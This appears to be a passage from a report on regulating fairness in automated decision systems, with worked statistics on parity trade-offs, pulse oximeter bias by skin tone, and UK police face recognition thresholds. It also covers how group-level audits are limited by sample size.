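The stricter combination also requires the regulator to know what the developer would have built without the rule. A developer could understate that baseline and present a weakened product as the best available. As a partial check, the regulator could ask for the group results of every version the developer tested. If a rejected version was better for A, no worse for B and no more prone to false alarms, the developer would have to explain why it isn't selling that version.

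## How the choice of measure changes which systems pass

A regulator who wants parity must choose which measure to equalise, because an imperfect system generally can't satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity when base rates differ between groups. This conflict is arithmetic, so it also applies to people who make yes-or-no decisions about others, such as doctors and judges.

### Why the parity measures conflict

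The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a short proof in 2017, during the argument over COMPAS. The proof links a group's base rate, its false negative rate (or miss rate), its false positive rate and the system's precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value.

Take a group of *N* people with a base rate of *p*. The condition affects *pN* of them, and the system finds *pN* × (1 − miss rate). If its precision is 80%, it gives one false alarm for every four correct flags. In general, it gives (1 − precision) ÷ precision false alarms for each correct flag. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't have the condition gives:

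false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, only their base rates can differ on the right-hand side. If the base rates do differ, the false positive rates must differ too. The table shows this for a system that, in each group, finds 80% of true cases and is correct in 80% of the cases it flags.

| | Group A | Group B |
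|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the condition | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| True cases found | 400 | 160 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| People without the condition | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Healthy people in group A are four times as likely to get a false alarm as healthy people in group B. This can happen without anyone treating them differently, because group B has fewer false alarms and more healthy people.

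A regulator could require equal false positive rates, but would have to give up something else. A system that found 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of healthy people in each group would satisfy equalised odds. But its flags would be correct 89% of the time in A and 67% in B, so a doctor would have good reason to trust a positive result less for a patient from B. Keeping precision at 80% and lowering A's false positive rate to 5% would be levelling down on a large scale, because the system could then find only 100 of the 500 cases in A.

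A standard would normally allow some tolerance, which makes the conflict milder for accurate systems. If a system found 98% of cases and 98% of its flags were correct in both groups, the false positive rates would be 2% in A and 0.5% in B, which is within a tolerance of 5 percentage points. But A's rate would still be four times B's, because the ratio depends only on the base rates. If a rule limited that ratio, as the four-fifths rule does for selection rates, the system would fail at any level of accuracy unless it gave no false alarms at all.

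The formula also helps explain the COMPAS figures. At Broward County's rearrest rates, equal precision and equal miss rates would have required a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The actual ratio was 1.9 because the tool also missed a smaller share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white ones.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in 2016 for systems that give scores, such as a 30% risk, instead of a yes or no. They considered three requirements:

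- Scores are calibrated, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the condition, in either group.
- People who have the condition get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the condition get the same average score in both groups.

Calibration means that the average score in a group equals its base rate. If people with the condition have an average score of *y* and people without it have an average score of *x*, then

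*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, and so *x* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

If *y* is 0.8 in both groups, *x* must be 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B. The two values of *x* can match only if the base rates are equal, or if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, meaning the system is certain and right about everyone. Kleinberg and his colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three requirements only when it is close to one of the theorem's two exceptions.

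Both results are about equality, so they don't prevent a regulator from setting several limits for each group. The system in the table would pass a standard that required at least 80% of cases found, at least 80% of flags correct and at most 20% false positives in every group. But a minimum for precision is hard to meet when a condition is rare. A test that finds 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people has a precision of 95% in a group where half the people are ill, but only 15% in a group where 1% are. Limits on misses and false positives avoid this problem because neither rate depends directly on the base rate.

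### Pulse oximeters

Pulse oximeters are sensors, not AI systems, but they are the clearest real test of how much the choice of rule matters. Laboratories can compare a device's reading with a volunteer's true oxygen level, and regulators have proposed several pass marks for the same devices.

An oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and uses the light that gets through to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and some devices read too high on dark skin, so a patient who needs oxygen may appear to be well. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues reported on hospital patients whose oximeters showed a fairly reassuring oxygen level of 92% to 96%. Blood tests showed a true level below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements on Black patients and 3.6% of those on white patients.

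Regulators usually judge overall accuracy by the root mean square error:

overall error = √(average of (reading − true level)²)

The 2013 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets a limit of 3% for this error, and the 2017 international standard allows 4%. Neither limits the difference between skin tones, and an overall limit can leave room for a large one. For any set of readings,

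overall error² = bias² + scatter²

where bias is the average error and scatter is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose a quarter of the volunteers have dark skin, the scatter is 2 points for everyone, and the device has no bias on light skin. It could then read almost 4.5 points too high on dark skin and still meet the 3% limit.

The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) proposed to close this gap. A device would need an overall error below 3%, and its largest difference in bias between skin tones would have to be below 3.5 points at low oxygen levels and below 1.5 points at high ones. A panel of experts that the FDA consulted in 2022 wanted oximeters to be more accurate for everyone and suggested lowering the limit on overall error. The panel also thought that skin pigment explained only part of the difference between patients, and that poor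 circulation was among the other causes.

A limit on the difference in bias can produce odd results, as three imaginary oximeters show. Again, a quarter of the volunteers have dark skin and the scatter is 2 points. A plus sign means the device reads too high.

| Oximeter | Bias on light skin | Bias on dark skin | Overall error | Error in the worse-served group | Difference in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
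| P | 0 | +3 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Q | −1 | +1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| R | +1.5 | +1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

P, Q and R all pass an overall limit of 3. If each group had to meet that limit separately, P would fail. The draft's limit of 1.5 points at high oxygen levels excludes both P and Q, although Q is more accurate than R for everyone.

Someone who favours parity could reply that doctors use one cut-off for all patients. If they give oxygen when the reading falls to 90%, a light-skinned patient on oximeter Q gets it at a true level of 91% and a dark-skinned patient at 89%. But on oximeter R, every patient gets it at a true level of 88.5%, so dark-skinned patients are slightly worse off than with Q. A regulator who mainly wants to prevent missed oxygen shortages could instead set a group minimum that limits how far a device may read too high in any group.

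### One set of devices, four results

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) describes a test of 34 oximeters under two existing rules and two that the researchers expected regulators to adopt. Healthy adults wore the devices while the researchers lowered their blood oxygen in stages, from normal levels to as little as 70%. The table gives the results for groups of 24 volunteers.

| Rule | What it limits | Devices that passed, out of 34 |
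|---|---|---|
| International standard, 2017 | Overall error, at most 4% | 28 |
| US guidance, 2013 | Overall error, at most 3% | 22 |
| Expected international standard | Overall error and the difference between skin tones | 21 |
| Expected US guidance | Overall error and the difference between skin tones, by different criteria | 1 |

Both expected rules combine an overall limit with a parity limit, yet 21 devices passed one rule and a single device passed the other. The general principle behind a rule is therefore a poor guide to how strict it will be. The outcome here depended on the size of the permitted difference and how the rule measured it, details that a committee may treat as technical.

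Many devices also failed the expected US rule without the fault that prompted it, which was reading higher on dark skin than on light skin. Only 11 of the 34 devices showed this fault across the whole range of oxygen levels, so at least 22 of the 33 that failed did not. Some were too inaccurate overall, as 12 devices had already missed the 3% limit in the 2013 guidance. Others may have given different readings for different skin tones at only some oxygen levels, or may have failed by chance because of which volunteers they were tested on.

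Luck clearly affected which devices passed. The researchers simulated choosing different volunteers and found that 18 devices could pass or fail depending on who was in the group. A manufacturer whose oximeter failed might only need to repeat the test with other people to pass. When a quarter of 24 volunteers have dark skin, the estimate for that group comes from just six people. More devices passed when the researchers used larger groups.

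The result of one in 34 is therefore a poor forecast of how many devices would meet the final US rule. The FDA's draft calls for at least 150 volunteers, and the researchers designed their study around what the FDA and ISO had told them beforehand. The volunteers were also healthy, so the test doesn't show how the devices perform on patients with poor circulation. The result is much better evidence that two reasonable-looking rules can produce different results for most of the devices on a list.

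The FDA hasn't finished the guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made completing it a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. Until the new guidance is complete, the 2013 guidance still applies, and 22 of the 34 devices met its limit. Both documents are recommendations, and a manufacturer may use another method if it satisfies the law.

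### Face recognition in British policing

An oximeter's maker fixes how it turns light into a reading, but users of face recognition software can change one of its settings. The same software can therefore pass a rule at one setting and fail it at another.

British police search for unknown suspects by comparing a photograph, often from CCTV or a phone, with about 19 million pictures of people in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system reports about 25,000 searches a month. The software scores each custody picture on how closely it resembles the photograph. If the police set a threshold, the software returns only pictures that score above it.

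In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested the software, which Cognitec makes. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, most of them from acting agencies, and combined some of their pictures with about 180,000 real custody pictures in a database. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Under a standard that counted only those searches, it would score 99.9%, with practically no difference between groups. But without a threshold, a search for someone who isn't in the database always returns the wrong people. The next table shows the results when the laboratory applied thresholds. The "wrong person" columns cover only searches for people who weren't in the database.

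| Threshold | Right person found: Asian | Right person found: Black | Right person found: white | Wrong person returned: Asian | Wrong person returned: Black | Wrong person returned: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
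| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removes the difference between groups in false matches but creates one in missed matches. At 0.80, the software finds nearly everyone, but almost everyone it falsely matches is Black or Asian. At 0.90, it makes no false matches, but it fails to find 13% of the Black people in the database and 2% of the Asian people.

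Which systems pass depends heavily on which of four possible rules is used. The first requires the software to find at least 95% of people and return a wrong person in at most 3% of searches, measured over everyone together. The second applies the same limits to each ethnic group. The third allows a gap of at most 1 percentage point between ethnic groups in the rate of right matches, and the fourth allows the same gap in the rate of wrong matches.

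| Threshold | Overall limits | Limits for each group | Gap in right matches | Gap in wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 0.85 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 0.80 | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| 0.75 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| 0.70 | fail | fail | pass | fail |

A threshold of 0.70 would pass a parity rule for right matches alone, but at that setting half of the searches for Black people who aren't in the database return an innocent person. A threshold of 0.80 would pass the overall limits, but Black people have false matches there in more than one search in 20 and white people almost never do. Only 0.85 passes the group limits. In the laboratory's results, the software at that setting found at least 95% of every group, including groups by age and by sex within each ethnicity, and no group had false matches in more than 1.2% of searches.

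This doesn't mean that the police should use 0.85. The test photographs were mostly clear, while CCTV pictures often aren't, and a blurred picture of the right person may score too low to appear. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so it contains many more people who happen to look like the suspect.

The laboratory's own fairness criterion was looser than any of the four pass marks. The laboratory considers a system equitable if the groups don't differ, if the difference isn't statistically significant, or if the difference has no real consequences for the people affected. A regulator would need to be careful with the second condition, because a small test finds few significant differences. Judging consequences makes more sense, but someone has to decide whose consequences count. The laboratory points out that a false match can make an innocent person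 a suspect, while a missed match does little to the person in the photograph, but a missed match may matter to the victim of the crime.

### How bad is the gap?

A single figure for an ethnic group can hide a large difference between women and men. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of false matches is 5.5% for Black people overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. A standard that set limits for ethnicity and for sex, but not for combinations of the two, would understate the problem for Black women.

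At 0.80, the false match rate was about 4 percentage points higher for Asian people than for white people, and about 5.5 points higher for Black people. These gaps are too large for chance to explain, and they are a more reliable measure than the ratio critics of the system often cite, which is that the rate for Asian people was 100 times the rate for white people. The white rate of 0.04% probably comes from a single false match, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

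An officer can't judge from either figure how far to trust a match, because that also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of searches in which the person is in the database. Suppose it is 10%. At a threshold of 0.80, 1,000 searches for white suspects would produce about 99 right matches and fewer than one wrong one. For Black suspects, 1,000 searches would also produce about 99 right matches, but about 50 wrong ones, so a third of the matches would be wrong. If half of the people were in the database, the same software with the same error rates would be wrong in only about 5% of its matches for Black suspects.

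The overall rate of false matches also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated that, at a threshold of 0.70, the software would return at least one false match in 34% of searches for people who weren't in the database if those people were split equally among the combinations of sex and ethnicity. If the searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, the figure would be 13%, because white men make up 69% of those arrests and have the lowest rate of false matches. The software would therefore fail an overall limit of 20% in the first case and meet it in the second.

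If police searches followed the arrest pattern, Black women would be about 1% of the people the police searched for and 9% of the people the software wrongly ranked first. White men would still be the largest group among the wrongly matched, at 29%. Someone who wanted to minimize wrong matches would therefore have reason to improve results for white men too, even though each of them faces a low risk.

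### The higher threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition software made more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the differences. But the share of searches that returned a possible match also fell, from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

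At the more recent rate of 25,000 searches a month, the change would have left about 10,500 more of them without a possible match. The council's documents describe this as a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". But the number of matches is a poor measure of effectiveness because it includes wrong matches. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 cut the share of people the software correctly found by only 7 points, from 99% to 92%.

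Perhaps most of the matches the police lost were of the wrong people, in which case the higher threshold saved officers time and did little harm. But poor photographs may have given many correct matches low scores, so that the police lost real suspects. The fall from 56% to 14% is consistent with either explanation. The police could have found out by checking how many of a sample of the lost matches were correct. Anyone who judges the system by total harm would need that number before choosing a threshold.

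The higher threshold reduced false matches for the groups that had the most of them, so it wasn't simply a case of levelling down. But it had a drawback for other people, because some crimes might have gone unsolved. Essex Police accepted a similar drawback when it paused its use of live face recognition, which scans people as they walk past a camera. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports that the force did so after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

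The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the national system uses. But the Home Office's *Summary* reports that the software finds more than 99% of people at the setting the police use. In the laboratory's results, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false matches are large. The *Summary* describes those differences only as a greater chance of wrongly including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". A reader would learn the overall score but not that the rate of false matches could be more than 5 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people.

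### The replacement

The Home Office has chosen new software from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the test with the same volunteers and the same number of searches. Idemia's software uses a different scoring scale, on which every correct match scored at least 3981 and every incorrect match at most 3051. With a threshold between those scores, the software made no errors.

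All four pass marks in the earlier table would approve it at that setting. Kleinberg and his colleagues allowed for this exception, a system that is right about everyone. Better software improved both the search for suspects and the equal treatment of groups, so the police may not have to choose between them for long.

Differences reappear at other settings, however. With a threshold of 2010, Idemia's software returned a wrong person in 5% of searches for people who weren't in the database. The rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the laboratory didn't find the differences by ethnicity statistically significant. With a threshold of 7727, the software found 98.3% of Asian men and 90.2% of Black women. Its gaps in false matches are much smaller than Cognitec's when the two products return a wrong person about equally often. At a setting where about 2% of searches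 returned a wrong person, Idemia's rate was 2.4% for Black people and 1.5% for white people. Cognitec's rates were 5.5% and 0.04% at a setting where the overall rate was 2.7%. But the gaps in correct matches are similar. When each product finds roughly 90% of people overall, the difference between Asian and Black people is about 10 points with Idemia's software and 11 with Cognitec's.

In the laboratory's tests, the new software made no errors within a certain range of thresholds on mostly good photographs. This is a narrower finding than the Home Office's description of the software as without bias. With blurred CCTV pictures, the scores of right and wrong matches may overlap, and the police would again have to decide which errors to accept.

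### What happened in 2026

In March 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the home secretary to ask whether the police were still using the old software (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026). The committee noted that ministers had promised only that the new software *could* run at settings without significant bias, and it asked whether the police would have to use those settings. It also passed on allegations from the campaign group Liberty that face recognition errors had led police to arrest innocent men from ethnic minorities, in one case after the laboratory had published its results. Until November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw.

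The Home Office had expected to bring in the new software during 2026, but in November its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said that forces could start using it "from next year". Most forces were therefore probably still searching with the old software more than two years after police chiefs learned about the bias.

In the meantime, human review is the main protection against a false match. The Home Office requires a trained operator and an investigating officer to review each match and look for other evidence before anyone acts on it. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, reports that police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know about this requirement, and that officers had relied too heavily on a match in a small number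 of cases. The laboratory tested only the software, so its figures can't show how many false matches the reviewers catch, or whether they catch as many for Black suspects as for white ones.

The government also plans to require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race before the police can use such technology. It didn't specify in its announcement which errors the tests would count or whether a force would have to use the same threshold as the test. Idemia's software would pass almost any test at a threshold of 3500. A force that wanted more leads could then lower the threshold to 2010, and one search in 11 for a Black woman who isn't in the database would return somebody else.

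## Can group performance be measured well enough to enforce?

A test gives only an estimate of a system's error rate. Chance could determine the result for 18 of the 34 oximeters in the previous section, and its effect grows as groups get smaller.

### How many trials does each group need?

Suppose a standard requires a detector to miss fewer than 1% of people in every group, and the laboratory wants 95% confidence in the result for each group. If the detector missed exactly 1% of people in a group, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials would be 0.99^*n*. That chance first falls below 5% at 299 trials, so the laboratory needs 299 trials without a miss for each group.

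Many good detectors would fail a test this small. A detector that misses 1 person in 200, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing, and one that misses 1 in 1,000 has a 74% chance. The laboratory can allow a few misses if it runs more trials, for example one miss in 473 trials or four in 913.

The trials must also be independent. Nine photographs of each of 400 people make 3,600 images, but a detector that misses someone once will probably miss them again. If results for the same person have a correlation of 0.5, those images provide only as much information as about 720 independent trials.

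Four age bands, two sexes and six skin tones make 48 groups, which need 14,352 trials at 299 per group. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 in every group would have less than a one in a million chance of completing all the trials without a miss. To give it an 89% chance of passing, the laboratory would have to run 913 trials per group, about 44,000 in total, and allow up to four misses in each group.

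*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups that a European audit might have to consider, based on six traits including ethnic background and nationality but not age. Running 299 trials for each group would take about 775,000 trials in total.

### Why testing many groups produces false alarms

A regulator could instead look for groups whose results are significantly worse than everyone else's. At the usual 5% threshold, each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. With 48 independent tests, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 1 − 0.95^48, or 91%.

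The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to about 0.1%. The Holm-Bonferroni method applies that strict threshold to the most significant result and slightly looser ones to the rest. Another common method, Benjamini-Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags, so it finds more real gaps but also produces more false alarms.

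Any correction for testing many groups makes real gaps harder to find. Suppose a detector finds 90% of people in general but only 85% of people in one group. Testing 316 members of that group gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. After a Bonferroni correction for 48 groups, that chance falls to about 40%, and raising it back to 80% would require testing about 660 members.

*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, compared every pair of groups with the Holm-Bonferroni method and set aside gaps below 5 percentage points as too small to matter. The largest gap was well above 5 points but wasn't statistically significant. The audit therefore didn't establish whether the system treated any group worse than another.

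Auditors also have to count the groups they examined but didn't report. If they search the results for badly served groups, as in the earlier chest X-ray study, they need to confirm their findings on new data.

### Why the largest gap is misleading

Suppose a detector finds exactly 90% of people in all 48 groups, and a laboratory tests 50 people from each. By chance alone, the gap between the best and worst results would average about 18 points, so the detector would almost certainly fail a 5-point limit on the gap even though it works equally well for every group. With 5,000 people in each group, the average gap would be about 2 points.

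Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that all six measures of disparity they examined have this problem. For the variance between groups, they give the size of the error:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

An auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all had a true accuracy of 80%. The usual 95% confidence intervals for the variance in accuracy across groups never included the correct value of zero, but corrected intervals included it 99.7% of the time. On real census data, a model seemed to detect high earners at different rates across races and age groups, but the differences were no longer significant after the correction.

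The error can also make comparisons between traits misleading. If a test divides the same people into 40 language groups and 15 age bands, the language groups are smaller on average, so the system will tend to look more unfair by language even when the true differences are the same. A developer can therefore look worse just because it reports results for more groups.

A few people can determine the largest measured gap between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) trained models on the COMPAS data and tested them on 1,235 defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. One model's largest gap in error rates was 100 percentage points with those eight people included and 29.6 points without them.

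Ignoring small groups makes the figures steadier but leaves those groups unprotected. Another proposal multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that, with a tolerance of 1 point, a group making up less than 1% of the population would have no protection, because even a gap of 100 points would pass. A developer could also pass by testing fewer people from a badly served group.

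### Treating fairness measures as estimates

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, argue that an auditor should report a confidence interval for each gap between groups and find a violation only if the interval excludes zero. A fixed threshold treats a group of ten people the same as a group of 10,000. Their method uses a standard formula for large groups and a Bayesian calculation for small ones, where the formula is unreliable.

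They also calculate when a group is too small to reveal a disadvantage. If a system refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals to establish a disadvantage. If the system refuses 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all refused. Even without discrimination, the system would refuse everyone in a group of 34 about 3% of the time.

A standard needs to specify both how large a gap matters and how certain the laboratory must be. If statistical significance were the only criterion, even a trivial gap would count as a violation in a very large test. With a million people in each group and detection rates near 90%, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

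### Who should bear the uncertainty?

When the evidence is unclear, a regulator can pass the system unless someone proves that it is bad for a group, or fail it unless the developer proves that it is good enough for every group. Himmelreich and colleagues call these the optimist's and the pessimist's approaches. If *m* is the measured rate in a group and *n* is the number of people tested, both use the interval

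*m* ± 1.64 × √(*m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *n*)

The optimist fails a system only when the top of the interval is below the required minimum, and the pessimist passes it only when the bottom is above the minimum. Here are the results for a minimum of 85%:

| People tested | Detected | Interval | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 65–95% | pass | fail |
| 20 | 90% | 79–100% | pass | fail |
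| 100 | 80% | 73–87% | pass | fail |
| 100 | 90% | 85.1–94.9% | pass | pass |
| 400 | 80% | 77–83% | fail | fail |
| 400 | 90% | 88–92% | pass | pass |

With 20 people, the optimist passes both detectors and the pessimist fails both, so the result depends on where the burden of proof lies. The optimist's approach exposes members of small groups to the risk that an untested system is dangerous to them. If the pessimist's approach is used instead, the developer has to pay for more testing, and people who would have benefited from the product have to wait.

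The optimist's approach also gives a developer a reason to test on very few people from a group, since a system tested that way can hardly fail. Himmelreich and colleagues checked this on public datasets and found that the optimist's measure generally improved with more data. But they added data to the models' training, which tends to make models better, and data used only for testing wouldn't have that benefit.

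With many groups, the optimist has to correct for multiple tests, which makes real problems harder to find. The pessimist doesn't, because a system that is bad for one group can still pass only by getting lucky in that group's test. But under the pessimist's approach, a good system can fail through bad luck in any one group's test.

When a system makes no errors in testing, the formula gives an interval with no width, so a single success would count as proof that the system never fails. A regulator would need to fix this flaw, which the exact calculation behind the 299 trials avoids.

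The pessimist's approach is easier to defend when the danger is serious, because the developer usually controls the product and can pay for the tests. But the approach is unreasonable for groups so small that nobody could ever recruit enough people to test.

### When a good model performs differently across groups

A well-measured performance gap between groups doesn't always mean the developer did something wrong. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* uses causal models, which are diagrams of what influences what, to show that even the best possible model can perform differently across groups when the groups' data differ.

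In one of its simulations, a condition affects 50% of one group and 10% of another. The model sees one measurement, which averages 1 in people who have the condition and −1 in people who don't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Suppose the condition is an illness. At these settings, the results for an ideal model that knows each person's group, and flags anyone more likely than not to be ill, work out as follows:

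| | Group with 50% ill | Group with 10% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 84% | 46% |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 16% | 2% |
| All answers that are right | 84% | 93% |

The illness affects the measurement in the same way in both groups. But where the illness is rare, a moderately high measurement more often comes from a healthy person, so the model should require a higher measurement before flagging anyone. A model that ignored group membership would find 72% of ill people and wrongly flag 8% of healthy people in each group. It would satisfy equalised odds but, if the groups were the same size, would make about a fifth more errors than a model that used group membership.

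Even so, the model misses more than half of the ill people in the second group. This is partly because the cut-off treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off would be a 10% chance of illness. The model would then find 98% of ill people in the first group and 84% in the second, with many more false alarms. It would meet an 80% minimum in both groups, but the gap between them would still be 14 points.

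The researchers recommend comparing each group with the whole population after weighting the population to resemble the group:

unexplained difference = group's result − result for the weighted population

An auditor can match the population to the group on the model's inputs, on how many people have the condition, or on the model's scores. If the difference disappears after matching on inputs, the groups differ in their mix of cases. Matching on scores tests whether a given score means the same chance of illness in each group. In the example above, only matching on scores would explain the gap. The researchers want auditors to choose the comparison based on what they know about the causes and report it alongside the ordinary results for each group.

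In a test of the method on Californian census data, differences in inputs explained much of the variation between ethnic groups when a model predicted income, but generally not when it predicted public health insurance.

These checks can also make a bad model look acceptable. A model might do equally badly on difficult cases in every group. If one group has more of those cases, matching on inputs would explain the whole gap, even if a better model could have closed it. The checks also can't detect errors in the records, such as the missing diagnoses of the women in the earlier example.

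### Groups too small to judge

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. If a group's detection rate is 15 points lower and the confidence interval runs from 4 to 26 points, the *significant excess* is 4 points. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero.

The paper also uses this idea in training, so that a model doesn't sacrifice accuracy to close gaps that may not exist. In one experiment on 1,000 German loan records with about 30 groups, almost none of the gaps were significant. Training with the evidence filter kept the model's loss at about 0.53, close to an ordinary model's. Without the filter, the loss rose to 0.69, about what a model would score by giving everyone a 50% chance of being a good borrower.

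The drawback is that the method does not act on a real gap when a group has too few cases to confirm it. The researchers created artificial groups in which a model found 70% of true cases, compared with 85% elsewhere. The test detected this 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when a group had five true cases, in about half when it had 30, and in about 95% when it had 120.

The paper therefore recommends classifying a group without a significant gap as *unresolved* rather than fairly treated. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical models, similarly flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and reports how likely the audit was to detect a difference of a given size.

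For an unresolved group, a regulator can ask for more data, combine the group with similar ones, or set a rule that doesn't depend on statistical significance. If there is reason to suspect harm, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests examining how the system makes decisions, which information it uses, how a trait could affect the outcome, and what the organisation has done in practice.

Evidence of this kind can be strong. A pickup's tall front end and the hospital software's focus on cost were good reasons to suspect a problem, even without statistics.

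### Who belongs to which group?

All these calculations require the auditor to know each person's group, but developers often haven't collected this information, and the law sometimes discourages them from asking for it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits organisations from processing data about ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This prohibition doesn't cover age or sex. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use the restricted data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. In the US, lenders generally may not ask credit card applicants about their race, but they must ask mortgage applicants.

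Auditors without this information sometimes guess race from surnames and addresses, and wrong guesses can hide a gap. Version 1 of the detector finds 97% of the 9,000 people in group A and 77% of the 1,000 in group B. Suppose the guesses are right for 90% of each group. The people labelled B would then be 900 members of B and 900 members of A, and the detector finds 87% of them. The measured gap falls from 20 points to about 10, and Version 1 appears to meet a minimum of 85% for B. An auditor who knew how often the guesses were wrong could correct for this, as long as wrong guesses weren't more common among the people the detector missed.

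For many products, a laboratory can avoid the problem by recruiting volunteers who agree to give their details, as the British face recognition tests did, so the company doesn't need to know its customers' race. This works less well for systems that predict things like illness or loan repayment, because the auditor needs records of what happened to people. Himmelreich and colleagues object to organisations avoiding data because collecting it might make their fairness figures look worse, but they don't argue that organisations should always collect more, since privacy matters too.

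The categories are also open to dispute. The Californian census study combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders into a group called "Other". This group had 8,910 members in the income data, compared with 412,572 white people. When the model ignored ethnicity, its scores were unreliable for the group, but the combined figure can't show which of these peoples were affected.

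Skin tone has several competing scales. Dermatologists designed the six-type Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin burns and tans. The newer Monk scale has ten shades and covers darker skin in more detail. People can disagree about which shade matches someone's skin, especially in a poorly lit photograph. An instrument that measures reflected light is more consistent, but the laboratory still has to decide which readings count as "dark".

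The best category depends on the suspected cause of the error. Skin tone is more useful than race for an oximeter because the device responds to pigment. Race was more useful for the hospital software because its error came from differences in care.

### What can regulators test now?

The next table shows roughly how many independent trials each group's test needs, at 95% confidence, for a system of the stated quality to have at least an 80% chance of passing.

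| Requirement | Actual performance | Trials in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Detect at least 85% | detects 90% | 280 |
| Miss fewer than 1 in 100 | misses 1 in 1,000 | 470 |
| Miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 | misses 1 in 100,000 | 47,000 |
| Gap between two groups below 5 points | detects 90% of both | 620 |
| Gap between two groups below 1 point | detects 90% of both | 15,400 |

Laboratories can already test whether a system meets a minimum accuracy of 85% or even 99% for each of perhaps a dozen groups, such as age bands, sexes and a few ranges of skin tone. Vehicle testers can use dummies for some of these groups and repeat the test as often as they like, although the results apply only to people the dummies resemble. Chatbot testers can easily generate thousands of prompts, but they need varied questions and reliable grading more than they need additional prompts.

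A limit of 5 points on the gap between two large groups is also practical. A limit of 1 point is practical only when trials are very cheap. A limit on the largest gap among dozens of small groups is impractical because the measured gap is mostly due to chance.

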